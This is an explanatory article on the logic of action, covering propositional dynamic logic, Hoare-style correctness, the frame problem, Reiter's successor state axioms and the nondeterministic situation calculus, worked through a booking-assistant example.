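# Specifying in logic what an AI agent's actions guarantee when their effects are only partly predictable

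## Actions, events and what a specification says about them

A formal specification of an action states, in a logical language, what will be true whenever an agent does something of that kind. Computer scientists write such specifications to prove that a program does what its designers wanted. Philosophers came to them through studying obligations and rights, which usually concern what somebody brings about and are hard to analyse without some account of what it is to bring something about.

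Specifying what an action guarantees is difficult because the same kind of action can have several outcomes. Suppose a customer asks a software assistant to cancel a booking, and the assistant sends the request. The booking may be cancelled with a refund, it may be cancelled without one, or the request may fail because the booking system is down. The specification needs a condition that is true in all of these cases and still useful.

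### States, transitions and events

A specification starts from a list of facts, such as "the booking is active", each of which is true or false at a given time. A *state* is a way things can be at a time. Logicians also call states *possible worlds* or *points*. Formally, a model has a set W of states and a valuation V, which gives for each fact p the set V(p) of states in which p is true; p is false in the rest. Because the states are defined independently of the valuation, two different states can agree on every listed fact. They may differ in something the list leaves out, or only in how the world reached them.

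A *transition* is a step from one state to a later one. Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, described events as transitions, such as a window being closed and then open. He also distinguished murder, which is a category of act, from the murder of Caesar, which happened once. The usual terms are *event token* for a single happening at one time and place, and *event type* for a description that many tokens can satisfy. One token can also satisfy many descriptions. In *On the Reconciliation of Logics of Agency and Logics of Event Types*, the logician Jan Broersen (2014) gives the example of somebody shutting a door, where the same event may be a closing of a door, a spending of energy and a slamming noise.

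Here, an *action* is an event token that occurs through an agent's involvement. Von Wright held instead that an act is the bringing about of a change and not itself a change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) lists later philosophers who likewise treat action as a relation between an agent and an event. Philosophers also disagree about how to count tokens, such as whether Brutus's stabbing of Caesar and his killing of Caesar were one event or two. The writer of a specification doesn't need to settle either dispute, because a specification attaches a condition to an event type and covers whatever tokens satisfy the description, however one counts them.

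Whether a guarantee is informative also depends on how the action is described. Von Wright used the word *result* for the change that belongs to an act by definition: nobody has opened a window unless the window ends up open, at least for a moment. He called what the act then causes its *consequences*. Opening a window may cool the room, but it will heat the room if the air outside is warmer. So "after an opening of the window, the window is open" is true by definition but uninformative, while "after an opening of the window, the room is cooler" is informative but sometimes false. Similarly, if "cancelling" simply means making a booking end, the customer learns nothing from a guarantee that cancelling ends the booking. To be informative, the specification must describe the action by what the agent does, such as sending a certain request, and state the hoped-for effect only in the guarantee.

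The result of an action also depends on the state in which it starts. A specification's *precondition* describes the state before the action, and its *postcondition* describes the state after it. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare gave the pair a standard form, {P} S {Q}, which means that if P is true before the program S runs, then Q is true when S finishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) distinguishes two readings of the formula. The weaker one applies only to runs that finish, while the stronger one also guarantees that S finishes.

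Some preconditions are a matter of logic, such as that a window must be closed before anyone can open it. Others depend on how the world works, and there is no natural point at which to stop listing them. Starting a car requires a charged battery and some fuel, but also, according to the same encyclopedia entry, weather that is not too cold, fingers strong enough to turn the key, and a motor in the car. Nobody writes all of these down, so even when the written precondition holds, the outcome can vary with the conditions left out.

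### The booking assistant

A small example makes this exact. There are three facts:

- b: the booking is active
- r: the service has paid the refund
- l: the log contains the request

In the start state, s0, b is true and the other two are false. The assistant can either *cancel* or *phone*, which are event types. To cancel, it sends a cancellation request through the software and writes the log entry at the same time. To phone, it rings the staff, which leaves no entry in the log. The booking service is in one of three conditions: normal, refund fault or system down. The list of facts does not include the service's condition, so from s0 each event type has three possible *outcomes*, the states that may result when an event of that type occurs.

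| Condition of the service | After cancel | After phone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | c1: not b, r, l | p1: not b, r, not l |
| Refund fault | c2: not b, not r, l | p2: b, not r, not l |
| System down | c3: b, not r, l | p3: not b, r, not l |

For example, staff might refuse to end a booking while they cannot refund it, and might end and refund bookings by hand when the system is down. The table has six distinct next states. The points p1 and p3 count separately even though they have the same valuation, meaning that they agree on all three facts.

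Relative to a stated model, a *guarantee* of an action is a condition that is true in every outcome the action leaves open. Cancel guarantees l. It does not guarantee that the booking ends, because the booking stays active in c3, and it does not guarantee the refund, because the customer gets none in c2 or c3. Each of these conditions is true in some outcome of cancel, which is a much weaker property and means only that the booking may end and the customer may get the refund. Cancel also guarantees that b and r are not both true, so the customer never ends up with both an active booking and a refund. Everything else that cancel guarantees about the three facts follows from l and this condition on b and r.

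Phone guarantees that l stays false and that exactly one of b and r is true. So after phone the customer has either the booking or the money, but which one is unpredictable. After cancel the customer may have neither. A specification that listed only what each action guarantees about each fact separately would not capture this difference, since neither action guarantees that the booking ends and neither guarantees the refund.

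An action can guarantee a result in this sense without bringing it about. In s0, b and r are already not both true, and cancel leaves this unchanged. Von Wright's notion of an act was stricter. If a spring pulls a door open as soon as it closes, then on his view nobody can perform the act of opening it, because the door would have opened anyway.

### Two accounts of an event

*Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) explains two ways to put an event into a model of this kind. In one, an event is the set of worlds in which it occurs. Among the six next states, "the booking ends" is the set {c1, c2, p1, p3}, and "the refund arrives" is {c1, p1, p3}. Segerberg's *The Logic of Deliberate Action* has a semantics of this form, in which events are subsets of a non-empty space of outcomes. Such events behave like propositions, so one can negate them, or join two with "and" by taking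 the worlds they share.

On the other account, an event is a relation between worlds, meaning a set of pairs that each consist of a starting world and an ending world. Cancel is the set {(s0, c1), (s0, c2), (s0, c3)}, and phone is {(s0, p1), (s0, p2), (s0, p3)}. The relations for simple events are given, and complex events are built from them. For example, doing one thing and then another links each pair in the first relation to the pairs in the second that start where it ends.

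The set for "the booking ends" contains outcomes of both cancel and phone, so it doesn't show how the booking ended. The relation for cancel does identify the means, but it lists only what could happen if the assistant were to cancel, not whether the assistant does so. Herzig and colleagues trace two families of logic to this difference. One family analyses sentences such as "I bring it about that the computer is on". Its best-known member is stit logic, short for "sees to it that", in which an agent's present choice ensures a condition. The other analyses sentences that also name the means, such as "I turn the computer on by pressing its power button". Its main member is dynamic logic, whose formulas name event types.

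Krister Segerberg's history of the logic of action, *Getting Started* (1992), names Anselm (1033–1109) as the field's patron saint, for his study of the formal properties of the Latin verb *facere*, "to do". If the field has a father, it is von Wright, who wanted a logic of norms and became convinced that it required a logic of action. Brian Chellas worked out the first full semantics in his 1969 dissertation on imperatives, with an operator for seeing to it that something is so. Segerberg complains that nothing in this semantics represents what the agent actually does. Vaughan Pratt filled that gap unintentionally in the 1970s, while looking for a way to verify programs. He introduced one operator for what is true after every terminating run of a program and another for what is true after some terminating run. An agent's options can then be treated as something like programs. Nuel Belnap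 and Michael Perloff began the work on stit in the late 1980s. Segerberg's *Outline of a Logic of Action* (2000) tried to combine stit with Pratt's approach, and Broersen's chapter criticizes that attempt and offers an alternative.

### Why the description leaves the outcome open

The action cancel has three possible outcomes in state s0. *Nondeterminism* means that one action can have several possible outcomes in the same state. The table does not show where the nondeterminism comes from. Broersen asks whether event types with several outcomes represent the agent's ignorance, a lack of control, or an environment that is itself undetermined. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, divides the cases further, and together Broersen and Werner suggest four sources.

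One source of unpredictability is chance. If the service fails at random just as the request arrives, even a full description of s0 does not settle whether c1, c2 or c3 comes next. Segerberg remarks that a determinist might want to allow only one path for each program from each starting point, but logic does not require this. With probabilities for the three conditions, one could also ask how likely the refund is, which is a different question from whether cancel guarantees it.

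An action's outcome can also depend on what other agents choose to do. In Werner's examples, a basketball player who never misses when alone may miss against a defender, and a man who cannot lift a couch alone may lift it with a friend's help. Werner therefore rejects the traditional picture of an action as a function from one state to the next. When several agents act at the same time, the next state depends on what all of them do. The booking table can be read this way, with the assistant choosing the column, the service (or the people who run it) choosing the row, and the two choices together determining the state. The distinction between chance and another agent's choice is partly a matter of convenience, since Segerberg allows nature to be treated as an agent.

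A third source of multiple outcomes is the way an action is described. Werner defines an action type as a class of tokens, and its possible consequences as everything that could follow from any token in the class. A type can therefore have several outcomes even in a world without chance, because its tokens can differ. For example, "cancel" covers cancelling while the service is normal, during a refund fault and while the system is down. Each of these narrower types has exactly one outcome in the table, but using them requires writing three specifications, and somebody has to know which one applies.

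The remaining case is ignorance. Suppose that the condition of the service is already fixed before the assistant acts, and add it to the list of facts. Three start states now replace s0, and cancel and phone each have a single outcome from each of them. The outcomes are determined, but the assistant may not know which start state it is in. (It may also have all the information it needs but lack the computing power to work out what follows, a case that Werner lists separately.) A guarantee that the assistant can rely on must then be true after cancel from all three start states, so cancel still guarantees that l is true and that b and r are not both true. However, the assistant can now find out which outcome each action would have by checking the status of the service before acting. If the service fails at random only when the request arrives, this check is useless, because there is nothing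 yet to find out.

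## The operator "after every occurrence of this event"

Propositional dynamic logic (PDL) is a formal language for stating what an event type guarantees. It treats an event as a relation between states and has two operators for each event type a. The formula [a]φ means that φ is true after every possible occurrence of a, and ⟨a⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. For example, "cancel guarantees a log entry" is written as [cancel]l, and "the customer may get the refund after cancel" as ⟨cancel⟩r.

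Pratt's original dynamic logic was about programs that compute with data, and its basic steps were assignments such as "set x to y + 1". Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*, replaced these steps with bare labels. Their version has no numbers or variables, so it cannot prove that a program adds correctly, but it applies to any kind of event, including a phone call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the logic of action accordingly treats dynamic logic as a general logic of action.

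### Formulas and events

PDL has two kinds of expression, formulas and events (which computer scientists call programs), and each kind can contain the other. The simplest formulas are facts such as b, together with ⊤, which is true in every state, and ⊥, which is true in none. Larger formulas use ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if ... then" and ↔ for "exactly when". If a is an event and φ is a formula, then [a]φ and ⟨a⟩φ are formulas too.

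A model consists of the states W and the valuation V, as before, and a third part R. For each simple event a, R(a) is the set of pairs (x, y) such that a can occur in x and lead to y. Such a model is a *labelled transition system*, because one can draw each pair as an arrow from x to y and label it with the name of the event. The truth conditions are:

- [a]φ is true in x if φ is true in every y for which (x, y) is in R(a).
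- ⟨a⟩φ is true in x if φ is true in at least one such y.

Only one operator is strictly necessary, since ⟨a⟩φ is equivalent to ¬[a]¬φ.

In the start state s0 of the booking example, [cancel]l and [cancel]¬(b ∧ r) are true. [cancel]¬b is false because of c3, and ⟨cancel⟩r is true because of c1. An event a is deterministic if ⟨a⟩φ → [a]φ is true for every φ, meaning that anything that may hold after the event must hold after it. Cancel is not deterministic, since ⟨cancel⟩r is true and [cancel]r is false.

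These formulas all describe single steps. PDL with only simple events is Hennessy–Milner logic, which Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner introduced in 1980 to study when two concurrent processes are equivalent. PDL adds four ways to build larger events. In the table, a and e are any events and ψ is any formula.

| Event | Meaning | When it leads from x to y | Axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| a; e | a, then e | a leads from x to some z, and e leads from z to y | [a; e]φ ↔ [a][e]φ |
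| a ∪ e | either a or e | a or e leads from x to y | [a ∪ e]φ ↔ [a]φ ∧ [e]φ |
| a∗ | a, any finite number of times, including none | a chain of a-steps leads from x to y, or x = y | [a∗]φ ↔ φ ∧ [a][a∗]φ |
| ψ? | go on only if ψ is true | x = y, and ψ is true in x | [ψ?]φ ↔ (ψ → φ) |

Familiar programming constructs are combinations of these. "If ψ then a, else e" is (ψ?; a) ∪ (¬ψ?; e), and "while ψ do a" is (ψ?; a)∗; ¬ψ?. The final test, ¬ψ?, rules out any run that leaves the loop while ψ still holds.

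PDL formulas can describe only the facts in a state and what can happen from there. Two states are *bisimilar* if they agree on every fact and each event possible in one has a counterpart in the other that leads to a bisimilar state. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* explains. The outcomes p1 and p3 of phone agree on all three facts. If the same things can happen after both, no PDL formula distinguishes them, even though the service was normal in one and down in the other.

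### Deriving a guarantee for two steps

The axioms let one work out what a compound event guarantees without listing its outcomes. Besides the four in the table, PDL has three general principles:

- Distribution: [a](φ → ψ) → ([a]φ → [a]ψ).
- Necessitation: if φ is provable, then so is [a]φ.
- Induction: φ ∧ [a∗](φ → [a]φ) → [a∗]φ.

The induction axiom is that if a condition φ is true now, and one more repetition of a would preserve φ however many times a has already been repeated, then φ is true after any number of repetitions.

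Distribution and necessitation together give *monotony*, the rule that if φ → ψ is provable, then so is [a]φ → [a]ψ. They also make [a](φ ∧ ψ) equivalent to [a]φ ∧ [a]ψ, so a guarantee can be split at an "and". It cannot always be split at an "or". In s0, for example, [phone](b ∨ r) is true, but [phone]b and [phone]r are both false.

Now suppose that the assistant cancels and then, if the booking is still active, phones. In PDL this is cancel; ((b?; phone) ∪ ¬b?).

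The booking table gives the outcomes of phone only from s0, so we need assumptions about phoning later. We assume that whenever b is true and r is false, phone has the same three possible effects on the booking and the refund as it does from s0, and that it leaves the log unchanged. (We have to state separately that the log is unchanged. The difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged is the frame problem.) We also assume that the service's condition can change between the two steps.

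Let G stand for l ∧ ¬(b ∧ r), so that G is true when the log contains the request and the customer does not have both the booking and the refund. There are two premises. The first is that [cancel]G is true in s0. The second is that (b ∧ G) → [phone]G is true in every state: if b and G are true then there has been no refund yet, so phone leaves exactly one of b and r true and keeps the log entry. The derivation is:

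1. G → (b → [phone]G), by rearranging the second premise.
2. G → [b?; phone]G, by the axioms for test and sequence.
3. G → [¬b?]G, by the axiom for test, since G → (¬b → G) is a truth of logic.
4. G → [(b?; phone) ∪ ¬b?]G, from steps 2 and 3 by the axiom for choice.
5. [cancel]G → [cancel][(b?; phone) ∪ ¬b?]G, from step 4 by monotony.
6. [cancel; ((b?; phone) ∪ ¬b?)]G is true in s0, from step 5 and the first premise by the axiom for sequence.

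The derivation does not need the induction axiom, because nothing repeats.

The phone call adds no guarantee about the three facts beyond G, which cancel alone already guarantees. For example, the system may be down when the assistant cancels and back up with a refund fault when it phones, in which case the staff leave the booking active. Whether the call makes a refund more likely is a question for probabilistic logics related to PDL, such as the one in *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026).

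The same two steps would guarantee ¬b if the service's condition had to stay the same throughout. The assistant phones only when cancelling has left the booking active, which happens only when the system is down, and the staff then end and refund the booking by hand. Expressing this requires adding the service's condition to the states. Otherwise c3 does not show why the booking is still active, and the axiom for sequence allows for every outcome that phone can have from there.

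### Completeness and complexity

A formula is *valid* if it is true in every state of every model. The axioms of PDL are sound, meaning that every provable formula is valid, and complete, meaning that every valid formula is provable. Segerberg proposed them in 1977 with an argument for completeness, but found a flaw in the argument early the next year. By the time he repaired it, Rohit Parikh had published what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the first proof. Logicians still adapt the system. *Propositional Dynamic Logic with Program Costs* (2026) proves completeness for a version in which running a program has a cost, and *A Complete Propositional Dynamic Logic for Regular Expressions with Lookahead* (2026) uses variants of Segerberg's axioms to reason about text-matching patterns.

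Checking whether a formula is true in a given finite model takes time proportional to the size of the input (Lange 2004). Deciding whether a formula is *satisfiable*, meaning true in some state of some model, is much harder. Fischer and Ladner showed that every satisfiable formula of size n has a model with at most 2ⁿ states, so a search can stop at that size. They also proved, without assuming that any other problem is hard, that any method must take nearly exponential time on some formulas. Pratt later found a method that needs only exponential time.

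A designer who has written down a small model can check a guarantee in it with little computation, but models grow quickly because k facts can have 2ᵏ different valuations. Problems without a single model to check are harder, such as deciding whether a list of requirements is consistent or whether one specification follows from another.

### Hoare triples, weakest preconditions and termination

The Hoare triple {P} S {Q}, read as covering only runs that finish, becomes P → [S]Q in PDL. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave separate rules for reasoning about such triples, which one can derive in PDL. For example, his rule of composition infers {P} S; T {R} from {P} S {Q} and {Q} T {R}. In PDL, monotony turns Q → [T]R into [S]Q → [S][T]R. Together with P → [S]Q, this gives P → [S][T]R, which is equivalent to P → [S; T]R by the axiom for sequence.

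His rule for loops depends on an *invariant*, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves. Suppose that instead of cancelling, the assistant phones until the booking ends, which is the event "while b do phone". Let E be the condition that exactly one of b and r is true. E is true in s0, and whenever E and b are both true, phone preserves E. By induction, E is true after any number of calls. The loop ends only when b is false, and then r must be true. So [while b do phone](¬b ∧ r) is true in s0, and the assistant seems able to guarantee the refund, which it could not do by cancelling or by phoning once.

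However, a refund fault could recur at every call, and then the assistant would phone forever. The formula would still be true, because it covers only the runs that finish. This reading of a Hoare triple is called *partial correctness*. The stronger reading, *total correctness*, also requires that every run finishes. The loop "while ⊤ do ⊤?" does nothing forever, so it is partially correct for any postcondition. Hoare acknowledged that his rules do not prove termination. He pointed out that a program can also fail to finish because it runs out of storage or time. Apart from ruling out infinite loops, he thought it was probably better to prove that a program is correct if it finishes, and to let the machine give a warning when it had to stop.

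Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) instead built termination into the definition. Its *weakest precondition* wp(S, Q) is true in exactly those states from which S is certain to finish with Q true. The *weakest liberal precondition* wlp(S, Q) drops the requirement to finish, so it equals [S]Q. It is the weakest in the sense that {P} S {Q}, on the partial reading, holds exactly when P implies wlp(S, Q). For the loop of phone calls and the postcondition ¬b ∧ r, wlp is true in s0 and wp is false.

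PDL alone cannot express this difference. *A Taxonomy of Hoare-Like Logics* (Verscht and Kaminski, 2024) compares a program that does nothing with one that either does nothing or loops forever. The two have the same pairs of starting and final states, because an infinite run has no final state. Adding ⟨S⟩⊤ to the specification doesn't help here, because it means only that some run finishes. It is enough when S is deterministic, because then there is only one run. For the general case, Robert Streett added a formula in 1982 that is true when an event can repeat forever. We can use it to define ∞(S), "S can run forever", and write total correctness as P → (¬∞(S) ∧ [S]Q).

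A run can also get stuck at a false test. Harel and Pratt, in *Nondeterminism in Logics of Programs*, argue that total correctness therefore depends on how a machine carries out a nondeterministic program. If the machine commits to one branch at a time, the specification must rule out both infinite runs and dead ends. If it can go back and try another branch, dead ends are harmless. If it explores all branches at once, an infinite run in one does not stop it from finishing in another. They found that Dijkstra's wp fits the machine that commits. That machine also seems the right model for the booking assistant, which cannot take back a cancellation request once the service has acted on it.

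### What the operator leaves out

If a cannot occur in a state, then [a]φ is true there for every φ, because there is no outcome in which φ could be false. Such a guarantee is *vacuous*. Suppose cancel cannot occur when there is no active booking. In c2 the customer has lost the booking and received no refund, yet [cancel]r is true there. [cancel]⊥ is also true there, and it means exactly that cancel cannot occur. Dijkstra excluded such cases for wp with his "Law of the Excluded Miracle", under which no starting state guarantees that a program will finish in a state where ⊥ is true.

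Harel and Pratt describe [a]φ as an upper bound on behaviour, which rules out outcomes without guaranteeing any, and ⟨a⟩φ as a lower bound. When φ is only about facts, removing possible outcomes from an event can never make [a]φ false. Refinement relies on this, since the refined system may do only what the original permits. But [a]φ is also true when a has no outcomes, so a booking service that blocked every cancellation would satisfy every guarantee of this kind about cancel. The specification should therefore also require that cancel can occur, written ⟨cancel⟩⊤, at least in the states where the customer is entitled to cancel.

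Even a non-vacuous guarantee does not imply that the event will occur. In s0, both [cancel]l and [phone]¬l are true, but whether the log will contain the request depends on what the assistant does.

[a]φ also does not identify who brings φ about. Event names do not mention an agent, and in c1 the service pays the refund. φ may not need to be brought about at all, as with ¬(b ∧ r) in s0, and by necessitation every event "guarantees" every logical truth, such as b ∨ ¬b. This is harmless for working out what one can rely on afterwards, but it makes [a]φ a poor basis for credit or blame.

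### Whose choice it is

By the axiom for choice, a ∪ e guarantees only what a and e both guarantee. So [cancel ∪ phone]l is false in s0, because a phone call leaves no log entry. This is the right result for a customer who doesn't know which action the assistant will take. But the assistant can choose cancel, and then l is certain.

Computer scientists call the first reading of choice *demonic* and the second *angelic*. *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) describes demonic choice as made by an adversary outside the programmer's control, typically a scheduler that can interleave events in any order. Angelic choice is made by the programmer. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) distinguishes the two by their preconditions: an angelic choice can produce a result if either option can, while a demonic choice guarantees a result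 only if both options can produce one.

Using [a] for demonic choices and ⟨a⟩ for angelic ones fails when an event involves both. For example, ⟨cancel ∪ phone⟩(¬b ∧ r) is true in s0 because either action ends the booking with a refund when the service is normal, but the assistant has no action that guarantees this result. The diamond operator ranges over the condition of the service as well as the choice of action, and the assistant can choose only the action.

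The agent programming language Golog avoids the problem because each action has exactly one possible outcome in each situation. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) explains that a Golog program can contain open choices, and that running it means finding a sequence of actions that brings the program to a legal end. If the actions are described correctly, a sequence that can reach a legal end will reach it. This would not be true of cancel, which has three possible outcomes in s0.

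If the assistant chooses only the column of the booking table, it can guarantee φ in one step when φ holds in every row of some column. In PDL, this condition is [cancel]φ ∨ [phone]φ. For longer programs, in which the assistant and the service take turns, Parikh's Game Logic adds a construction that swaps the two players' roles.

Angelic and demonic choices also swap roles between a program and its specification. In the proof rules of *Multi-language Program Logics* (2026), someone reasoning about an implementation may pick its angelic values and must handle every demonic one, while for a specification they may pick the demonic values and must handle every angelic one. A demonic choice in a specification therefore gives a range of permitted behaviours, and the implementation only has to match one of them.

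## Writing down an action's effects and the environment's reply

The derivation about cancelling and then phoning relied on premises that are not part of PDL. Someone has to write down how a phone call affects the booking and the refund, and that it leaves the log unchanged. AI researchers have studied how to write such premises since the 1960s, often in the *situation calculus*, John McCarthy's 1963 logical language for reasoning about change. They ran into three difficulties, now called the frame problem, the qualification problem and the ramification problem.

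### Non-effects, obstacles and indirect effects

The *frame problem* is how to avoid listing everything that an action leaves unchanged. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of ten light bulbs, with 1,024 possible on/off combinations. Flipping a switch changes one bulb, and a natural description of the action would mention only that bulb, which leaves open whether the other nine change. Adding a separate axiom for each fact that each action leaves unchanged takes roughly as many axioms as the number of facts times the number of actions.

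The *qualification problem* is how to state when an action has its normal effect without listing every possible obstacle. For example, flipping a switch does not light the bulb if a war between two neighbouring countries has destroyed the power line. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues think this problem arises in all modelling, not only in representing actions, because every model leaves out part of the physical situation.

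The *ramification problem* is how to cover indirect effects without listing them under every action. Flipping the switch lights the bulb, the bulb lights the room, and someone can now read there. A description of the switch would not naturally include this last effect, which follows from a general law that people can read in a lit room. One remedy is to separate basic facts, which actions change directly, from derived facts, which the laws determine. In the booking example, "the customer has neither a booking nor a refund" is a derived fact because b and r determine it, so the descriptions of cancel and phone need not mention it.

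Early work on the frame problem tried to favour the course of events with the least change. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1986 how this can fail, using the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a living person, who should die. But the description also allows the gun to unload itself during the wait, so that the person survives. Minimizing exceptions to the rule that facts persist does not favour either version, since each contains one exception. In the first the person stops being alive, and in the second the gun stops being loaded. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the version in which changes happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer here but the wrong one in other examples.

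### Reiter's successor state axiom

In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed a solution that needs no preference among courses of events. For each fact, the writer gives one *successor state axiom*, which states exactly when the fact will be true after an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the logic of action translates the axiom into dynamic logic, extended so that a variable A can stand for any action. Leaving out the objects that the fact is about, the axiom for a fact F is, for every A:

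Poss(A) → ([A]F ↔ (γ⁺(A) ∨ (F ∧ ¬γ⁻(A))))

Its terms are:

- Poss(A): action A is possible now.
- [A]F: F is true after A.
- γ⁺(A): the conditions for A to make F true hold now.
- γ⁻(A): the conditions for A to make F false hold now.
- F, on the right: F is already true.

F is true after a possible action exactly when the action makes it true, or when it was true before and the action does not make it false.

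The encyclopedia's example is a vase that someone can drop or repair. Dropping breaks it if it is fragile, and repairing makes it whole. For a single vase, the axiom is:

Poss(A) → ([A]broken ↔ ((A = drop ∧ fragile) ∨ (broken ∧ A ≠ repair)))

If A is drop and the vase is fragile, the right-hand side is true, so the vase is broken afterwards. If A is repair, both parts of the right-hand side are false, so the vase is whole afterwards. For any other action, such as polishing the vase, the right-hand side reduces to "broken", so the vase is broken afterwards if and only if it was broken before. One axiom therefore covers all the actions that have no effect on the vase. The writer also gives a precondition axiom for each action: dropping is possible if someone is holding the vase, and repairing is possible if it is broken. The specification therefore has one axiom per fact and one per action.

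The symbol ↔ adds the strong assumption that nothing breaks the vase except the listed actions in the listed conditions. Ordinary descriptions of effects support only the claim that those actions break it in those conditions. Brachman and Levesque (2005) also consider an object that breaks because a bomb explodes next to it. If exploding a bomb is a possible action but the vase axiom omits it, the axiom implies that an intact vase survives the explosion. Reiter's method therefore applies to a *closed system*, in which the writer knows all the relevant actions and all the facts that can change. The method also does not remove the qualification problem, because the writer lists some preconditions and declares that they are enough.

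Reiter stated his axioms in the situation calculus, where S0 is the initial situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. A *situation* is thus a history of actions, and [a]F is written F(do(a, s)). *Regression* replaces this formula with the right-hand side of F's axiom, which gives an equivalent formula about s, one step earlier, and repeats this until only S0 remains. For example, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use regression to show that a switch is up after two flips if and only if it was up at the start.

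### Adding the environment's reaction

Successor state axioms require each action to have a single outcome. In s0, [cancel]r is false, so a successor state axiom for r would imply that there is no refund after cancel, even though there is one when the service is normal. In earlier work on a logic for nondeterministic actions, Boutilier and Friedman concluded that some of the main intuitions behind Reiter's solution had to be given up.

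*The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2021) keeps the method by dividing each step into two parts. The agent picks an *agent action* A(x), where x stands for whatever the action is applied to, and the environment then picks a *reaction* e. Together they form the complete action, or *system action*, A(x, e), which has exactly one outcome. The reaction can represent another agent's choice, chance or a condition that nobody has checked.

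Making the reaction a parameter of the action avoids additions to the theory that two other approaches need. The first treats the outcomes of a coin toss as two ordinary actions, "flip heads" and "flip tails". Because an agent cannot decide to flip heads, the theory must also state that the agent cannot tell the two actions apart beforehand. The second approach avoids this by treating "heads" and "tails" as outside events that follow the toss, but it needs axioms to ensure that one of them happens at the right time.

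There are two kinds of precondition. PossAg(A(x), s) means that the agent can perform A(x) in s, and Poss(A(x, e), s) means that the complete action can occur there. De Giacomo and Lespérance impose two requirements on them:

- *Reaction independence*: for every e, if Poss(A(x, e), s) is true, then so is PossAg(A(x), s).
- *Reaction existence*: if PossAg(A(x), s) is true, then Poss(A(x, e), s) is true for at least one e.

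Reaction independence means whether the agent can act does not depend on how the environment will react. For example, "the service will process the request" cannot be a precondition for sending a cancellation request, because the assistant would need the reply before sending the request. Reaction existence means the environment cannot block an action whose precondition holds. The designer must prove this to ensure that a guarantee about a single available action is never vacuous.

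### The booking example with reactions

The three conditions of the service become three reactions: normal, fault and down. We assume that the assistant can cancel or phone exactly when the booking is active:

- PossAg(cancel, s) ↔ b(s)
- PossAg(phone, s) ↔ b(s)

All three reactions are possible whenever the agent action is, so both requirements hold. The table of outcomes then becomes three successor state axioms:

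- b(do(a, s)) ↔ b(s) ∧ a ≠ cancel(normal) ∧ a ≠ cancel(fault) ∧ a ≠ phone(normal) ∧ a ≠ phone(down)
- r(do(a, s)) ↔ a = cancel(normal) ∨ a = phone(normal) ∨ a = phone(down) ∨ r(s)
- l(do(a, s)) ↔ ∃e (a = cancel(e)) ∨ l(s)

In the last axiom, ∃e means "for some reaction e". If a is phone(e), the part about cancel is false whatever e is, so l(do(phone(e), s)) is equivalent to l(s). The axiom for l therefore implies that phoning leaves the log unchanged, which we previously had to assume separately. The outcomes p1 and p3 agree on all three facts, but they are distinct situations because one history contains phone(normal) and the other contains phone(down).

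De Giacomo and Lespérance define CertainlyAfter(A(x), φ, s) to mean that φ is true after A(x) under every possible reaction, and PossiblyAfter(A(x), φ, s) to mean that it is true under at least one. For a single action these match [a]φ and ⟨a⟩φ. For a sequence of actions, CertainlyAfter covers only the runs in which every action can be carried out. Suppose the assistant intends to cancel and then phone, whatever happens. It can phone only if the booking is still active, which requires that the reaction to the cancellation was *down*. After the phone call, exactly one of b and r is true. So "exactly one of b and r" is certainly true after the sequence, even though a refund fault at the first step would leave the customer with neither and the assistant unable to phone. To exclude such cases, De Giacomo and Lespérance define ForcesAfter, which also requires that the agent can carry out the whole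 sequence under every reaction. They compare this difference to the one between partial and total correctness. They also prove that, for any specific sequence of agent actions, regression still reduces each of these conditions to a formula about the initial situation.

The possible reactions can differ between situations. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) describes a robot that moves between locations, where a move can leave it vulnerable only if the destination is risky. This restriction is a precondition on the reaction, while the agent's own precondition is only that the robot is at the starting point and a path connects the two places. The booking example could similarly include the service's condition as a fact that determines the reaction.

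### What a plan can promise

A plan for an uncertain environment must specify what to do after each possible reaction. The usual setting is *fully observable nondeterministic planning*, in which the agent cannot control an action's outcome but can see it before acting again. *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan.

| Plan | What it promises | Booking example |
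|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some sequence of reactions leads to the goal | Cancel, to get a refund |
| Strong | Every sequence of reactions leads to the goal | Cancel, to get a log entry |
| Strong cyclic | Until the goal is reached, it always remains reachable by following the plan | Phone until the booking ends, to get a refund |

De Giacomo and Lespérance define when an agent can force a goal, meaning that it has a strong plan. The situations from which it can do so form the smallest set that contains every situation where the goal is true and every situation where the agent has an available action that leads into the set however the environment reacts. Taking the smallest set excludes plans that put off the goal forever. A single diamond operator cannot express the requirement that *some* agent action works for *every* reaction.

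The assistant has no strong plan for getting the refund. If a refund fault occurs after cancelling, there is no booking left to cancel or phone about, and a refund fault can also occur on every phone call. Phoning repeatedly is still a strong cyclic plan, because after each failed call the next one may succeed. Cancelling first and phoning if the booking is still active is only a weak plan, because it can end with neither a booking nor a refund.

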